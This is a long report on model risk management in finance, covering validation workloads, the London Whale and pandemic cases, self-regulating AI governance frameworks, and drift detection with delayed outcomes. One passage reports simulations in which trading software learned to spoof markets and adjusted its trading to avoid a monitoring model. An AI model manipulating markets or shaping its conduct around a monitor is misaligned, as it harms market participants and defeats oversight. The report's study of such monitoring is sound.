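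Evidence on workload is better, though it doesn't all agree. Kurshan and colleagues cite growth of 10–25% in the number of models at large firms. But Deloitte (2025) found that numbers had been stable since 2023, averaging 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized ones and 365 at large ones. In McKinsey's survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, validation volumes rose by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation the next year. Deloitte and McKinsey could both be right, since a bank can validate more often without owning more models. Averages also hide large differences in scale. In *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 44 banks, some teams manage 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999.

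Staffing hasn't clearly kept up with the workload. The Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found about as many validation staff in 2022 as in 2021, with a median of two developers for every validator. The Risk.net study describes a growing AI workload with no increase in resources, and banks of all sizes told ProSight that they had fewer people than they needed.

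Part of the shortage comes from how banks use the people they have. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, another piece from the Risk.net study, banks complain that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. ProSight similarly found that more than half of respondents review even their lower-risk models every 12 months. SR 26-2 lets US banks do much less for immaterial models, which would free up some validators without any automation.

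Many AI systems get no validation at all, so complaints about slow review don't apply to them. In 2024, only 44% of respondents told RMA that they always validated their AI and machine-learning tools, and 12% said they never did. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59% of institutions recorded AI systems in an inventory separate from other models, up from 14% in 2025, and 42% of respondents said they never validate the systems in that inventory. Many of these systems are probably chatbots and writing aids rather than credit models.

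Kurshan and colleagues also cite a report that US financial firms spent around $80 billion on compliance in 2019, and they note that the firms paid close to $320 billion in regulatory fines between 2008 and 2016. Neither figure is strong evidence about model review, because compliance spending covers far more than models, including checks for money laundering, and the fines cover regulatory breaches of every kind during and after the financial crisis. To show that manual review fails, one would need to know how many of the fines involved a model that reviewers had approved, and what banks would have paid with a different kind of review.

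### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 the pandemic changed borrowers' behaviour and the economy within weeks, which tested models everywhere at once. Kurshan and colleagues said that year that most AI models in finance had serious problems with accuracy and reliability. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports a milder result from an August 2020 survey. Around 35% of banks, or about nine of the 26 in the sample, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, though the 26 together held around 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, too few for the Bank of England to include.

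The survey doesn't show how much worse the models got or how much money depended on them. August 2020 was also too early to see a one-year default model fail on loans from that spring, so the true share of affected banks may have been higher.

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a fuller account of the same survey, explains that traditional models also needed recalibrating because unemployment rose and lenders let mortgage borrowers postpone payments. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that machine learning performed worse than logistic regression would have.

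The Bank of England sensibly concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation, but the pandemic is better evidence that banks correct models slowly than that they notice problems slowly. In April 2020, banks knew without a monitoring system that something had changed, and the harder part was responding. Kurshan and colleagues say that firms struggled to recalibrate, retrain and replace their models, partly because so little of the work was automated and partly because development and governance were so complex.

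### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show a different weakness. The bank's Chief Investment Office traded credit derivatives on such a large scale that the press called one of its traders the London Whale. The value of these derivatives depends on whether borrowers, such as companies, repay their debts. The bank limited the office's risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 trading days out of 100.

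According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the trades pushed the office over its limits in the first quarter of 2012. During the same period, the bank kept the old limits but introduced a new VaR model that produced much lower figures, so the office could keep adding risk without exceeding them. Losses passed $6 billion. The OCC found the bank's model risk management inadequate, and the bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

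JPMorgan's new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets that staff had to complete by hand, according to the bank's own report on its London Whale losses, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. One calculation mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, every change looked half as big as it was. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would come out as 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

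Back-testing can reveal an error of this size fairly quickly. If daily results follow a normal distribution and the error halves the whole VaR estimate, losses exceed the estimate on about 20 days in 100 instead of 5.

None of this involved machine learning. The formula was in a spreadsheet that anyone could read, and reviewers are supposed to be good at checking this kind of model. The need to fill in spreadsheets by hand came up during the review, but the bank used the model anyway. Errors are easier to find in a readable model, but people still have to look for them and act on what they find.

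Automation would not necessarily have done better. An automatic alert tied to the VaR limit would not have triggered, because the VaR figure was too low. A more useful control would have run the old and new models on the same positions and blocked the switch until someone explained the difference. A person would also have had to judge whether the old limits still made sense with the new measure.

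### What people and delay contribute

People can use knowledge that isn't in the model's data. In 2020, payment holidays allowed missed payments to fall while unemployment rose. A system that automatically recalibrated a loan model to recent missed payments might have lowered its risk estimates just as borrowers were losing their jobs. A validator who read the news would have known that payment holidays were keeping missed payments low.

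A separate team can also raise objections that the lending unit would prefer not to hear. In ProSight's survey, 89% of institutions had their model-risk staff report to an independent control group such as risk management. Among respondents, 82% said a review can produce a new finding, 68% said reviews sometimes lead the bank to validate a model again, and 40% said their institution would stop using a model with a severe enough problem until someone fixed it. The respondents are model-risk professionals describing their own work, and their answers don't show how many of the findings were correct, but they suggest that manual review changes what banks do. Automated monitoring would lose some of this independence if the lending unit chose the thresholds.

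Independent review is less reliable after launch. The Risk.net study found strong validation before deployment, but when a model in use breached its thresholds, even some large lenders decided case by case how to escalate the problem. Many banks had no documented plan for what to do if one of their most important models failed.

Delay can also protect a bank. Some shifts are temporary, and a bank that retrains its loan model on two unusual months will let those months influence its later decisions. JPMorgan might have lost less if its new VaR model had spent longer in review, because the old one was already showing breaches.

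But waiting protects a bank only from faults in the new model. Meanwhile, the old model stays in use with whatever faults it has, and the bank turns down some applicants who would have repaid their loans. The delay can help staff find errors, such as a wrong formula, only if they spend it testing the model rather than waiting for the next committee meeting. To know how much time it could safely save, a bank would need to measure how much of a review its staff spend on testing, and none of these surveys reports that.

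## What would a self-regulating system consist of?

Under manual review, a bank learns about its loan model mostly from reports that developers write. Kurshan and colleagues compare this to a robot with no camera and no steering, and they propose building monitoring and control into the system that runs the model. Software modules beside the model would monitor its inputs and outputs, generate the reports and, in some cases, change what the bank does with an estimate. Their paper divides these functions into eight capabilities. "Self-regulating" describes the whole system, and the model itself can be an ordinary one, such as boosted trees or a logistic regression.

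### What the modules watch

The other capabilities depend on continuous monitoring. For the loan model, it might cover the following:

| What the system monitors | Example in the loan model |
|---|---|
| Vital statistics | Applications scored per day |
| Inputs | Whether incomes and debts still resemble those in the development data |
| Data the model may not use | Whether postcodes track applicants' race or age |
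| Outputs | Approval rates and, much later, defaults |
| New patterns and anomalies | A sudden cluster of near-identical applications |

Monitoring may need data that the model is not allowed to use. For example, checking whether postcodes act as a stand-in for race requires comparing the two. A separate module can make the comparison without giving the model the sensitive data, but only if the bank holds such data or can estimate it.

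Kurshan and colleagues also want separate modules for data quality, fairness and explanation. The data-quality module looks for missing or out-of-range values, and the fairness module compares results across groups. The explanation module supplies reasons to customers, regulators and auditors, but if it uses SHAP, those reasons will be no more reliable than SHAP.

The system would also generate reports automatically, listing the metrics, the number of alerts and a "compliance confidence score", though the paper doesn't explain how to calculate that score. For a bank that already checks its model daily, automatic reports would remove most of the remaining delay.

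### Keeping the rules outside the model

Kurshan and colleagues suggest that governance staff maintain a library of templates for developers to adapt to each model, so that a bank with dozens of models doesn't have to build these modules from scratch each time. A fairness template might compare the model's accuracy for different groups and raise an alert if the gap exceeds a limit. Because regulators have not agreed on universal limits, each firm would set its own according to how much risk it accepts. Common templates would reduce the differences between review teams, but a firm with lax limits could still report no breaches.

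The modules run in the same system as the model but are separate from it, so staff can change a rule without retraining the model. Suppose a bank has 40 credit models and allows an accuracy gap of up to five percentage points between men and women. If it lowers the limit to three, staff change one number in the shared module, and the system can check all 40 models against the new limit the same day. If developers had built the limit into each model's training, they would have to retrain all 40 models and send them back through the committees.

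The same separation could let a bank that lends in several territories run one loan model with a different set of modules in each, instead of building the model to meet the strictest territory's rules.

Changing a rule doesn't change the models it applies to, though. If six of the 40 models exceed the new limit, the system can flag them and perhaps adjust their scores, but developers may still have to rebuild them. A separate module also can't fully enforce some rules. If a regulator bans the use of postcodes, the module can detect that a model uses them but can't remove what the model learned from them.

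Shared modules also spread mistakes. One wrong number in a template would affect all 40 models, whereas separate review teams tend to make different errors. Some modules would themselves contain models. A fixed limit probably isn't a model under SR 26-2, but an anomaly detector based on statistical theory could be, and someone would then have to validate it too.

### One cycle in the loan model

This example, which is not from Kurshan and colleagues, shows how their components could fit together. Suppose the bank scores 1,000 loan applications a week, and 70% of applicants in the development data had no missed payments in the past two years. A credit bureau then stops recording payments that are less than 30 days late without telling the bank.

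The signal comes the next week, when 79% of applicants appear to have no missed payments. The bank has set a threshold of five percentage points above or below the reference figure, because chance alone would rarely move the weekly share by more than three. The system therefore sends the model's owner and a validator an alert that names the variable and lists the affected applicants.

The error matters because the model relies on missed payments. If an applicant's only missed payment disappears from the record, the logistic version's estimate can fall from 9.5% to 5%, and the bank approves a loan it meant to decline.

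A governance controller then collects the modules' results and proposes a response. Kurshan and colleagues list three kinds: a prepared response to a known scenario, an alternative model for the affected customers, and an adjustment to the scores. Here the controller proposes a simpler "shadow" model that has been running in the background and doesn't use missed payments.

In the early stages of the framework, a person would decide whether to accept the proposal. The data alone can't show whether the bureau changed its records or borrowers really began paying on time, and each calls for a different response. The validator calls the bureau, learns of the change and approves the shadow model until the bank can repair the data feed. The system records the reading, the threshold, the proposal, the validator's name and reason, and the date the approval expires.

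The bank can then turn the incident into a stress test. Kurshan and colleagues want firms to collect the failures and weak points that monitoring finds and test later versions of the model against them. The bank could take 10,000 old applications, delete the short delays and count how many decisions change. If too many of a new version's decisions change, the developers fix it before launch. Such tests would give committees a measurable target, so committees could spend less time asking developers to justify individual parameters.

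Developers could use the same modules while they build a model. A fairness module might detect the problem with postcodes in the first month, months before a committee would find it in the eighth. But tests based on past failures miss new kinds of failure. A bank that built its tests in 2019 could not have based any of them on an incident like the payment holidays of 2020. Kurshan and colleagues would therefore add scenarios from other models, and tests from regulators and vendors as these become available.

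### A proposal without an experiment

*Towards Self-Regulating AI* offers a general approach for each firm to adapt. Automation would start with alerts to people and expand gradually, and AI would take a larger part in governance only later. Kurshan and colleagues don't aim to automate governance fully, and they say the system can't guarantee compliance.

The researchers also report no experiment and give no figures for how many faults the system would catch, how many false alarms it would raise or how much review time it would save. The savings would depend partly on the firm's willingness to simplify its committees, as they acknowledge, because a bank that kept every committee would pay for those as well as the modules.

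### From one model to a whole market

Five years later, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, extended the idea to generative AI and to agents, and from single firms to the whole financial system. Their framework has four layers, which differ in who runs them:

| Layer | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm, beside each model | Monitors and restricts the model within milliseconds |
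| Firm-level governance | The firm | Combines signals from all its models and applies its policies |
| External regulation | Regulators | Looks for patterns across firms |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Checks the controls and the evidence |

If the change in the credit bureau example affected 12 banks, each would see one odd variable in its own data. A regulator that saw anonymised figures from all 12 could work out much sooner that the odd variables had a common cause.

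*The Agentic Regulator* also adds detail to parts of the 2020 design. At the firm level, software turns a written policy, such as a maximum daily loss, into a check that the modules can run. Every intervention goes into a log that nobody can alter, and the firm can trace each decision to the version of the policy in force at the time. An auditor could then tell whether a model broke a rule that already applied or one introduced later.

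Regulators could also issue compulsory updates, such as a new limit on bias, through their layer. That would be quick, but a faulty update would reach every firm at once. The framework's main protection against such shared failures is overlapping modules with different designs and suppliers. That variety would reduce the savings from common templates, and Kurshan, Balch and Byrd don't estimate the cost.

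The paper doesn't test its framework either. The abstract describes a case study in which the layers "quarantine harmful behavior in real time", but the case study only suggests where existing tools might fit. It concerns spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to complete them. In earlier simulations, trading software learned to spoof when its only goal was profit. Researchers countered one such system with a second model trained to detect spoofing, and the trading model eventually had to trade without spoofing to avoid detection. This is some evidence for running a monitoring module alongside a model, but none of these studies ran the framework's four layers together.

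### A monitor with test results

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, also propose four layers, but they divide them by what can go wrong:

- The policy layer covers the goal a firm gives its system, such as how it weighs a missed fraud against declining a genuine customer.
- The engineering layer contains the monitors and the controls that stop the system.
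- The composition layer covers failures that arise when components from different suppliers work together.
- The systemic layer covers the danger that many firms' systems will make the same trades.

The researchers' main addition is a monitor, which they tested only on synthetic data. In one test, a trading system adjusted how much it traded over 500 periods, trading less when costs were high. At first, a one-unit rise in cost reduced the trade by 0.2 units, but from period 300 the researchers increased that reduction to 1.2 units. The trades stayed within the system's size limit, so a rule that checked only their size would have missed the change.

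The monitor estimates "regret", meaning how much worse the system would do, by its own objective, if it acted on the average cost instead of the actual one. Regret is higher when the system reacts more strongly to costs. If decisions respond linearly to cost, regret is half the reaction multiplied by the variance of the cost. With a variance of 1, regret started at 0.10. After the change it rose to 0.53, rather than the 0.60 given by this formula, because the size limit cut off the reaction in a quarter of the periods.

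A monitor that could rerun the decision step with different costs and everything else unchanged raised an alarm 7 periods after the change, compared with 55 for one that had only a record of past costs and decisions. Neither gave a false alarm in the 100 periods used to check for them. Aldridge and Krawciw repeated the test with other settings, using 30 random seeds for each. The monitor with reruns took 4 to 11 periods on average and the other took about three times as long, so the first test overstates the usual difference.

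In a second test, closer to consumer banking, a simulated fraud model began to rely on a feature that stood in for a protected characteristic, such as race. The researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the overall share of declined transactions at 12.5%. Wrongful declines of genuine customers rose from 11% to 25% in the affected group and fell to 5% among everyone else. The overall decline rate and fraud losses never triggered an alarm, but a version of the monitor that measures how far wrong decisions fall from the threshold triggered one after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions.

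A fairness module that tracked wrongful declines in that group would probably have detected such a large change too. The new monitor's advantage is that no one has to specify which group to watch. It was less reliable when the change was smaller, and caught 83% of cases at one lower setting. It also requires data on which transactions were fraudulent, which takes weeks to become available. The equivalent data for the loan model would take up to a year.

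The researchers chose both the data and the faults, so the tests show that the monitor can work, but not how often it would work in a bank. They also tested only the monitor, not the whole framework. In a separate simulation of two trading agents, the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3% when their trades were crowded, but that simulation also used synthetic data.

### What firms run today

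The best recent evidence on practice comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers. The 196 respondents included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage.

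Most of these firms therefore have rules that a self-regulating system could apply, but many lack the monitoring it would need. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) also reports that 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum, and that controls were stronger before deployment than after. Manual review is also stronger before deployment than after.

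The monitoring figure may leave out some firms that track their models' accuracy, because Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes these safeguards as controls on data risk. For firms that do report it, ongoing monitoring could mean checking a dashboard every second or a spreadsheet every quarter. The half of firms that report it may not run half of the AI systems, since ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the systems reported.

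The same month, the FCA published observations of individual firms that show similar gaps. Some firms had deployed AI before setting up governance, and staff had no clear route for escalating risks that emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that others did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. In the loan example, that would be like replacing the model but keeping the old model's thresholds.

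Figures for US asset managers are weaker. Aldridge and Krawciw examined regulatory filings from 100 of the largest and found that 75 disclosed some use of AI. Of those 75, 24 also disclosed a formal governance policy, though the others may have policies they didn't disclose. In an informal LinkedIn poll by the same researchers, 88% of finance professionals said they had no working governance framework for AI agents. Aldridge and Krawciw think the true share is higher, but a self-selected poll can't establish that.

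For insurers, the evidence is mostly about what firms want. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought traditional validation would become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Several also wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, which is close to what Kurshan and colleagues proposed in 2020. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so it isn't clear how many insurers shared these views.

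Software from outside suppliers may be the hardest obstacle. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems.

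A bank can still monitor what it sends to a supplier's model and what comes back. But if the supplier changes the model overnight, the bank may see only that its results have shifted. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms log the supplier's model version with every output and secure a contractual right to rerun the supplier's decision step with altered inputs. In their trading test, that access cut the delay from 55 periods to 7.

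## What can monitoring detect before the outcomes are known?

After a bank makes a loan, it can take a year to find out whether the model's estimate was right. Until then, the monitoring modules can check little besides the applications and the model's output. Some faults show up in this data within days, but others don't appear in it at all.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how outcomes depend on those data. Let X stand for the facts about an applicant and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. The loan model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of default given the facts. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, and John both distinguish three kinds of drift:

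| Kind | What changes | Example in the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the mix of applicants | The bank advertises at universities, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30% |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X), the risk of a given applicant | Rents rise, and tenants with the same recorded income and debts default twice as often |
| Change in base rates | P(Y), the overall share of defaults | Defaults rise from 4% to 6% of all loans |

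These kinds of change overlap. The overall default rate is the average risk across all borrowers, so it can rise because riskier people apply or because the same people have become riskier. The model's estimate for each applicant may still be right in the first case, but in the second the model is wrong and the bank needs to recalibrate or rebuild it.

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes how customers can cause concept drift. A data scientist at a large bank explained that customers could manipulate their account activity if they knew busy accounts earned higher loan limits. Activity then becomes a poorer guide to repayment. The bank responded by capping how far activity alone could raise a limit and basing 85% of the final score on credit-bureau data.

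### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks usually measure covariate drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now (p) with the share in the development data (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and every band that grows or shrinks adds to it. Take the credit bureau that stopped recording payments less than 30 days late, after which the share of applicants with no missed payments rose from 70% to 79%. With plausible figures for the other two bands, the calculation looks like this:

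| Missed payments | Development (q) | Now (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 79% | 0.09 | 0.121 | 0.011 |
| One | 20% | 13% | −0.07 | −0.431 | 0.030 |
| Two or more | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.004 |
| Total (PSI) | | | | | 0.046 |

Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. Many firms use 0.2 as the upper threshold instead. Under either version, the bank would ignore the bureau's change, even though it was approving loans it meant to decline.

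*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Lewis gave the thresholds in an example, without linking them to a defined size of shift or to the number of applicants. The number of applicants matters a lot because chance produces a larger PSI when there are fewer of them. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. Chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of (bands − 1)/applicants, which is 0.002 for three bands and 1,000 applicants. The bureau's change produced a value 23 times as large, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion weeks.

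In small samples, PSI can be high by chance. With ten bands and 50 applicants, it averages 0.18 even when nothing has changed. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case, 23.6% of samples exceeded 0.25. With 500 applicants and a real shift of 0.1, only 0.03% of samples exceeded 0.25. PSI was accurate in the larger samples, since 0.1 is well below 0.25, so the low rate is a failure only if a shift of that size matters to the bank.

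Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic that lets the bank first decide how much change it can tolerate in any band, for example five percentage points. The alarm threshold then depends on the sample size and the number of bands. This approach is better, but their recommended setting ties the tolerance to sampling error, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. With 10,000 borrowers spread evenly over 20 risk grades, or 500 in each, the warning level corresponds to a shift of about 15 borrowers per grade. Many banks wouldn't care about a shift that small. For the loan model, a more sensible tolerance would be based on how many lending decisions a shift would change.

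Monitoring only the model's average estimate is riskier still. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that a change in one variable can lower applicants' estimated risk while a change in another raises it, leaving the average unchanged. The bank therefore needs to check each variable as well as the final estimate.

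### Drift that does no harm

A bank can't tell from an alarm about inputs whether its customers have changed or only how their data is recorded. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for its marketing. This adds an enquiry to every potential customer's record and pushes some over the limit, though none of them has become less likely to repay. The bank should then repair the variable, whereas a real change in customers might call for a new model.

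Some drift leaves the model's performance almost unchanged. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and evaluated it on loans from 2017 and 2018. Card utilisation, the share of available revolving credit that borrowers had used, drifted more than any other input. Its PSI against the training period rose from 0.097 in 2017, in the "no action" range, to 0.331 in 2018, well past the threshold for rebuilding the model. Yet the model ranked borrowers about equally well in both years, with an AUC of 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018.

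On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the model went from 1.8 times as good as random guessing to 1.9 times. Its score fell from 0.41 to 0.30, but random guessing scores about the default rate on this measure, and the default rate fell from 23.1% to 15.8%.

Tiwari calibrated the probabilities, but the estimates for 2018 still differed from observed default rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points, a large error for a lender with a fixed cut-off. The PSI couldn't have shown that the ranking was sound or that the probabilities were inaccurate. Tiwari also left out loans that were still running, which may explain some of the fall in defaults.

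### How long the outcomes take

The wait for outcomes depends on the type of decision. Solozobov puts it at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud, because customers have to notice and dispute a charge, and at months to years for insurance claims. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a companion study on credit, gives 12 to 36 months for loans that run to maturity.

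If the delay in learning outcomes is unrelated to the model or the outcome, the measured performance is only out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from cases in which the outcome, or the model's own decision, affects which results the firm sees, making the measured performance biased as well as out of date.

Loans belong to the second group because a default can happen in month four, but the bank must wait twelve months to know that a borrower has not defaulted within a year. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans in January and 20 borrowers default within six months. If the system counts only loans with a final outcome, the default rate is 100%. If it counts the other 980 loans as good, the rate is 2%. A better estimate uses the timing of defaults in earlier years. If half of a year's defaults usually happen in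 the first six months, the bank can expect 40 defaults over the year, or 4%.

This method can reveal concept drift months early because it uses real defaults. However, it assumes the timing of defaults stays the same. Payment holidays in 2020 broke that assumption by postponing missed payments. Early-warning measures such as missed first payments have the same weakness.

When fraud labels arrive late, a good detector can seem inaccurate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) followed up 20 accounts that its system had flagged. All 20 had been banned, and records pointed to payment fraud, but many of the bans came under later fraud cases. An evaluation on the day of the alert would have counted the warnings about those accounts as false alarms.

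### Outcomes that never arrive

Credit outcome data is also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Similarly, when a fraud system blocks a payment, the bank may not learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that tests on accepted loans overstate how well a model would perform on all applicants, because the accepted borrowers are those an earlier model scored as safest. This bias is harder to correct when staff use information that the model doesn't have. If loan officers decline people because of court judgments that aren't in the data, the accepted borrowers differ from the declined ones in a way that no one can reconstruct from the recorded variables.

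One common remedy, called reject inference, is to guess the missing outcomes and train the model on them. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this unusually well because their data included loans that a lender had approved at random, and they found only modest gains. Correcting the evaluation helped more. Their method combines the known outcomes with prior knowledge about how many declined applicants would have defaulted, and using it to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%. When the method is used for monitoring, though, that prior knowledge can go out of date.

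Random approvals are the more direct solution, and a bank can estimate their cost. Suppose it approves 300 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have declined, lends each $5,000, and 20% default without repaying anything. The bank loses $300,000, less any interest the others pay, and has to wait a year to learn the group's default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The test could be worthwhile for a large portfolio, especially if the bank has been turning away people who would have repaid.

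### Why input monitors miss concept drift

A monitor that uses only a model's inputs and estimates can't detect a change in the default rate that leaves both unchanged. Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans next month, and the model predicts that 4% of the borrowers will default. The applicants' incomes, debts and missed payments, and the model's estimates, could be the same whether 4% or 8% go on to default. The monitor would then receive identical data in both cases and be equally likely to raise an alarm. Its detection rate for this kind of drift therefore equals its false-alarm rate, whatever algorithm it uses.

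This can easily happen in lending. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the inputs of a debt-collection model may stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. In fraud, criminals have a reason to cause it deliberately, by making their transactions look ordinary.

An assumption about what has changed can make detection possible. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies the case in which the overall share of defaults changes but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Suppose 40% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have a missed payment on record. If the default rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of all borrowers with a missed payment rises from 11.5% to 13%. Under this assumption, a monitor can calculate the new default rate from the 13% share. But the share could also reach 13% because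 a credit bureau started recording shorter delays, and the calculation would then give a default rate of 10% even though the true rate was still 5%.

Solozobov tested how far label-free monitoring gets on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The first 30 days served as the reference, and the next five 30-day windows were for monitoring. Three monitors tracked the inputs, the distribution of the scores and the model's uncertainty, and Solozobov combined them into one score. The changes were artificial:

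| Simulated change | What Solozobov altered | Windows in which the score reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | Added random noise to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | Added noise and changed some fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs | Relabelled frauds as genuine | 0 of 5 |

As with the two months, the result had to be zero because Solozobov didn't change the inputs, so the monitors' readings were the same as without drift. The third case was not pure concept drift, because relabelling also changed the base rate, cutting the fraud rate to 0.2% by the last window.

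The test conditions favoured detection, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The noise was strong enough to push the input monitor to its limit in every window. Solozobov also counted a detection when the combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value for an undisturbed copy of the same window, and a bank has no such copy of this month's applications. Even without added drift, the score fell below the study's threshold for adequate evidence in the last two windows, because fewer and older labels were available.

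Solozobov also simulated blind periods (the time between a decision and its outcome) of 30 to 180 days. By day 60, a score for the quality of the evidence had fallen to 0.42 without drift and to 0.24 with concept drift. The rates of decay were built into the simulation, so these scores only illustrate the problem.

Solozobov lists other signals that might catch some concept drift, including disagreement between models, complaints and staff overrides, but didn't test them. Disagreement can reveal drift only if the drift affects the models' predictions differently. A challenger model trained on the same old loans as the model in use will probably make the same mistake after rents rise.

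### Estimating performance from the model's own probabilities

A bank can also estimate performance from the probabilities the model produces. If it approves 800 people with an estimated risk of 3% and 200 with a risk of 6%, it should expect 24 + 12 = 36 defaults, or 3.6%. If the mix changes to 500 and 500, the expected rate rises to 4.5%. The bank gets this forecast immediately, and the PSI can't provide it. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest version uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a variant that sets a confidence threshold on labelled data and counts how many new cases exceed it.

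*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses such a method to classify objects in the sky, sets out two conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 6% of people with an estimated default risk of 6% do default, and there must be no concept drift. In preliminary tests on other real data, the method became less accurate when there was concept drift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces a newer tool that similarly requires the meaning of the labels to stay the same.

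Predicted probabilities are often poorly calibrated even without drift. In Tiwari's study, the raw XGBoost probabilities differed from observed default rates by an average of 28.6 percentage points because training gave extra weight to defaults. Any performance estimate based on those probabilities would have been unreliable. Calibrating them cut the gap to 5.9 points, still more than a third of the 2018 default rate.

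Concept drift causes a worse failure because the output shows no sign of it. If the true risk of every borrower doubles while the inputs stay the same, the bank still forecasts 3.6% while the actual rate rises to 7.2%. Solozobov calls the method circular because it depends on calibration, which concept drift destroys, and says it typically makes the model look better than it is.

The 2025 study's own method tracks gradual change step by step and needs true labels for selected cases when its estimate becomes too uncertain. A fraud team could get these labels by phoning customers about a few hundred transactions, but a lender can't get them for three-month-old loans because the outcomes don't exist yet.

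### False alarms

A monitor that does detect changes can still be useless if it raises too many alarms, since staff may start to ignore them. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data, and the PSI threshold was 0.2:

| Records per batch | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
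| Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

PSI produced no false alarms with batches of 300 or more. The loan model scores 1,000 applications a week, or about 140 a day, so daily checks would often produce false alarms, while weekly checks would be fine.

Singh used Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 variables for predicting people's incomes, rather than financial data. The alarm rate at small batches is also higher than expected in theory. With ten bands, a large, fixed reference sample and a batch size of 100, one variable's PSI should exceed 0.2 on about 2% of days, and 14 independent variables should together cause an alarm on perhaps a quarter to a third of days, but Singh found 97%. A small reference sample could explain the difference because it adds noise, but Singh doesn't report the size of the sample used for the PSI. A bank shouldn't treat 200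 or 250 as a universal minimum batch size. It can find its own by drawing random batches from its development data and recording how high the PSI goes by chance, much as du Pisanie and colleagues suggest.

Singh also tested other detectors. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. When Singh shifted people's ages by 20 years, with batches of 200, it raised an alarm on 90% of days, compared with 84% for the PSI. For a five-year shift, it raised an alarm on 30% of days, compared with 40% for the PSI. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the variables at once, gave few false alarms but missed every one of these shifts.

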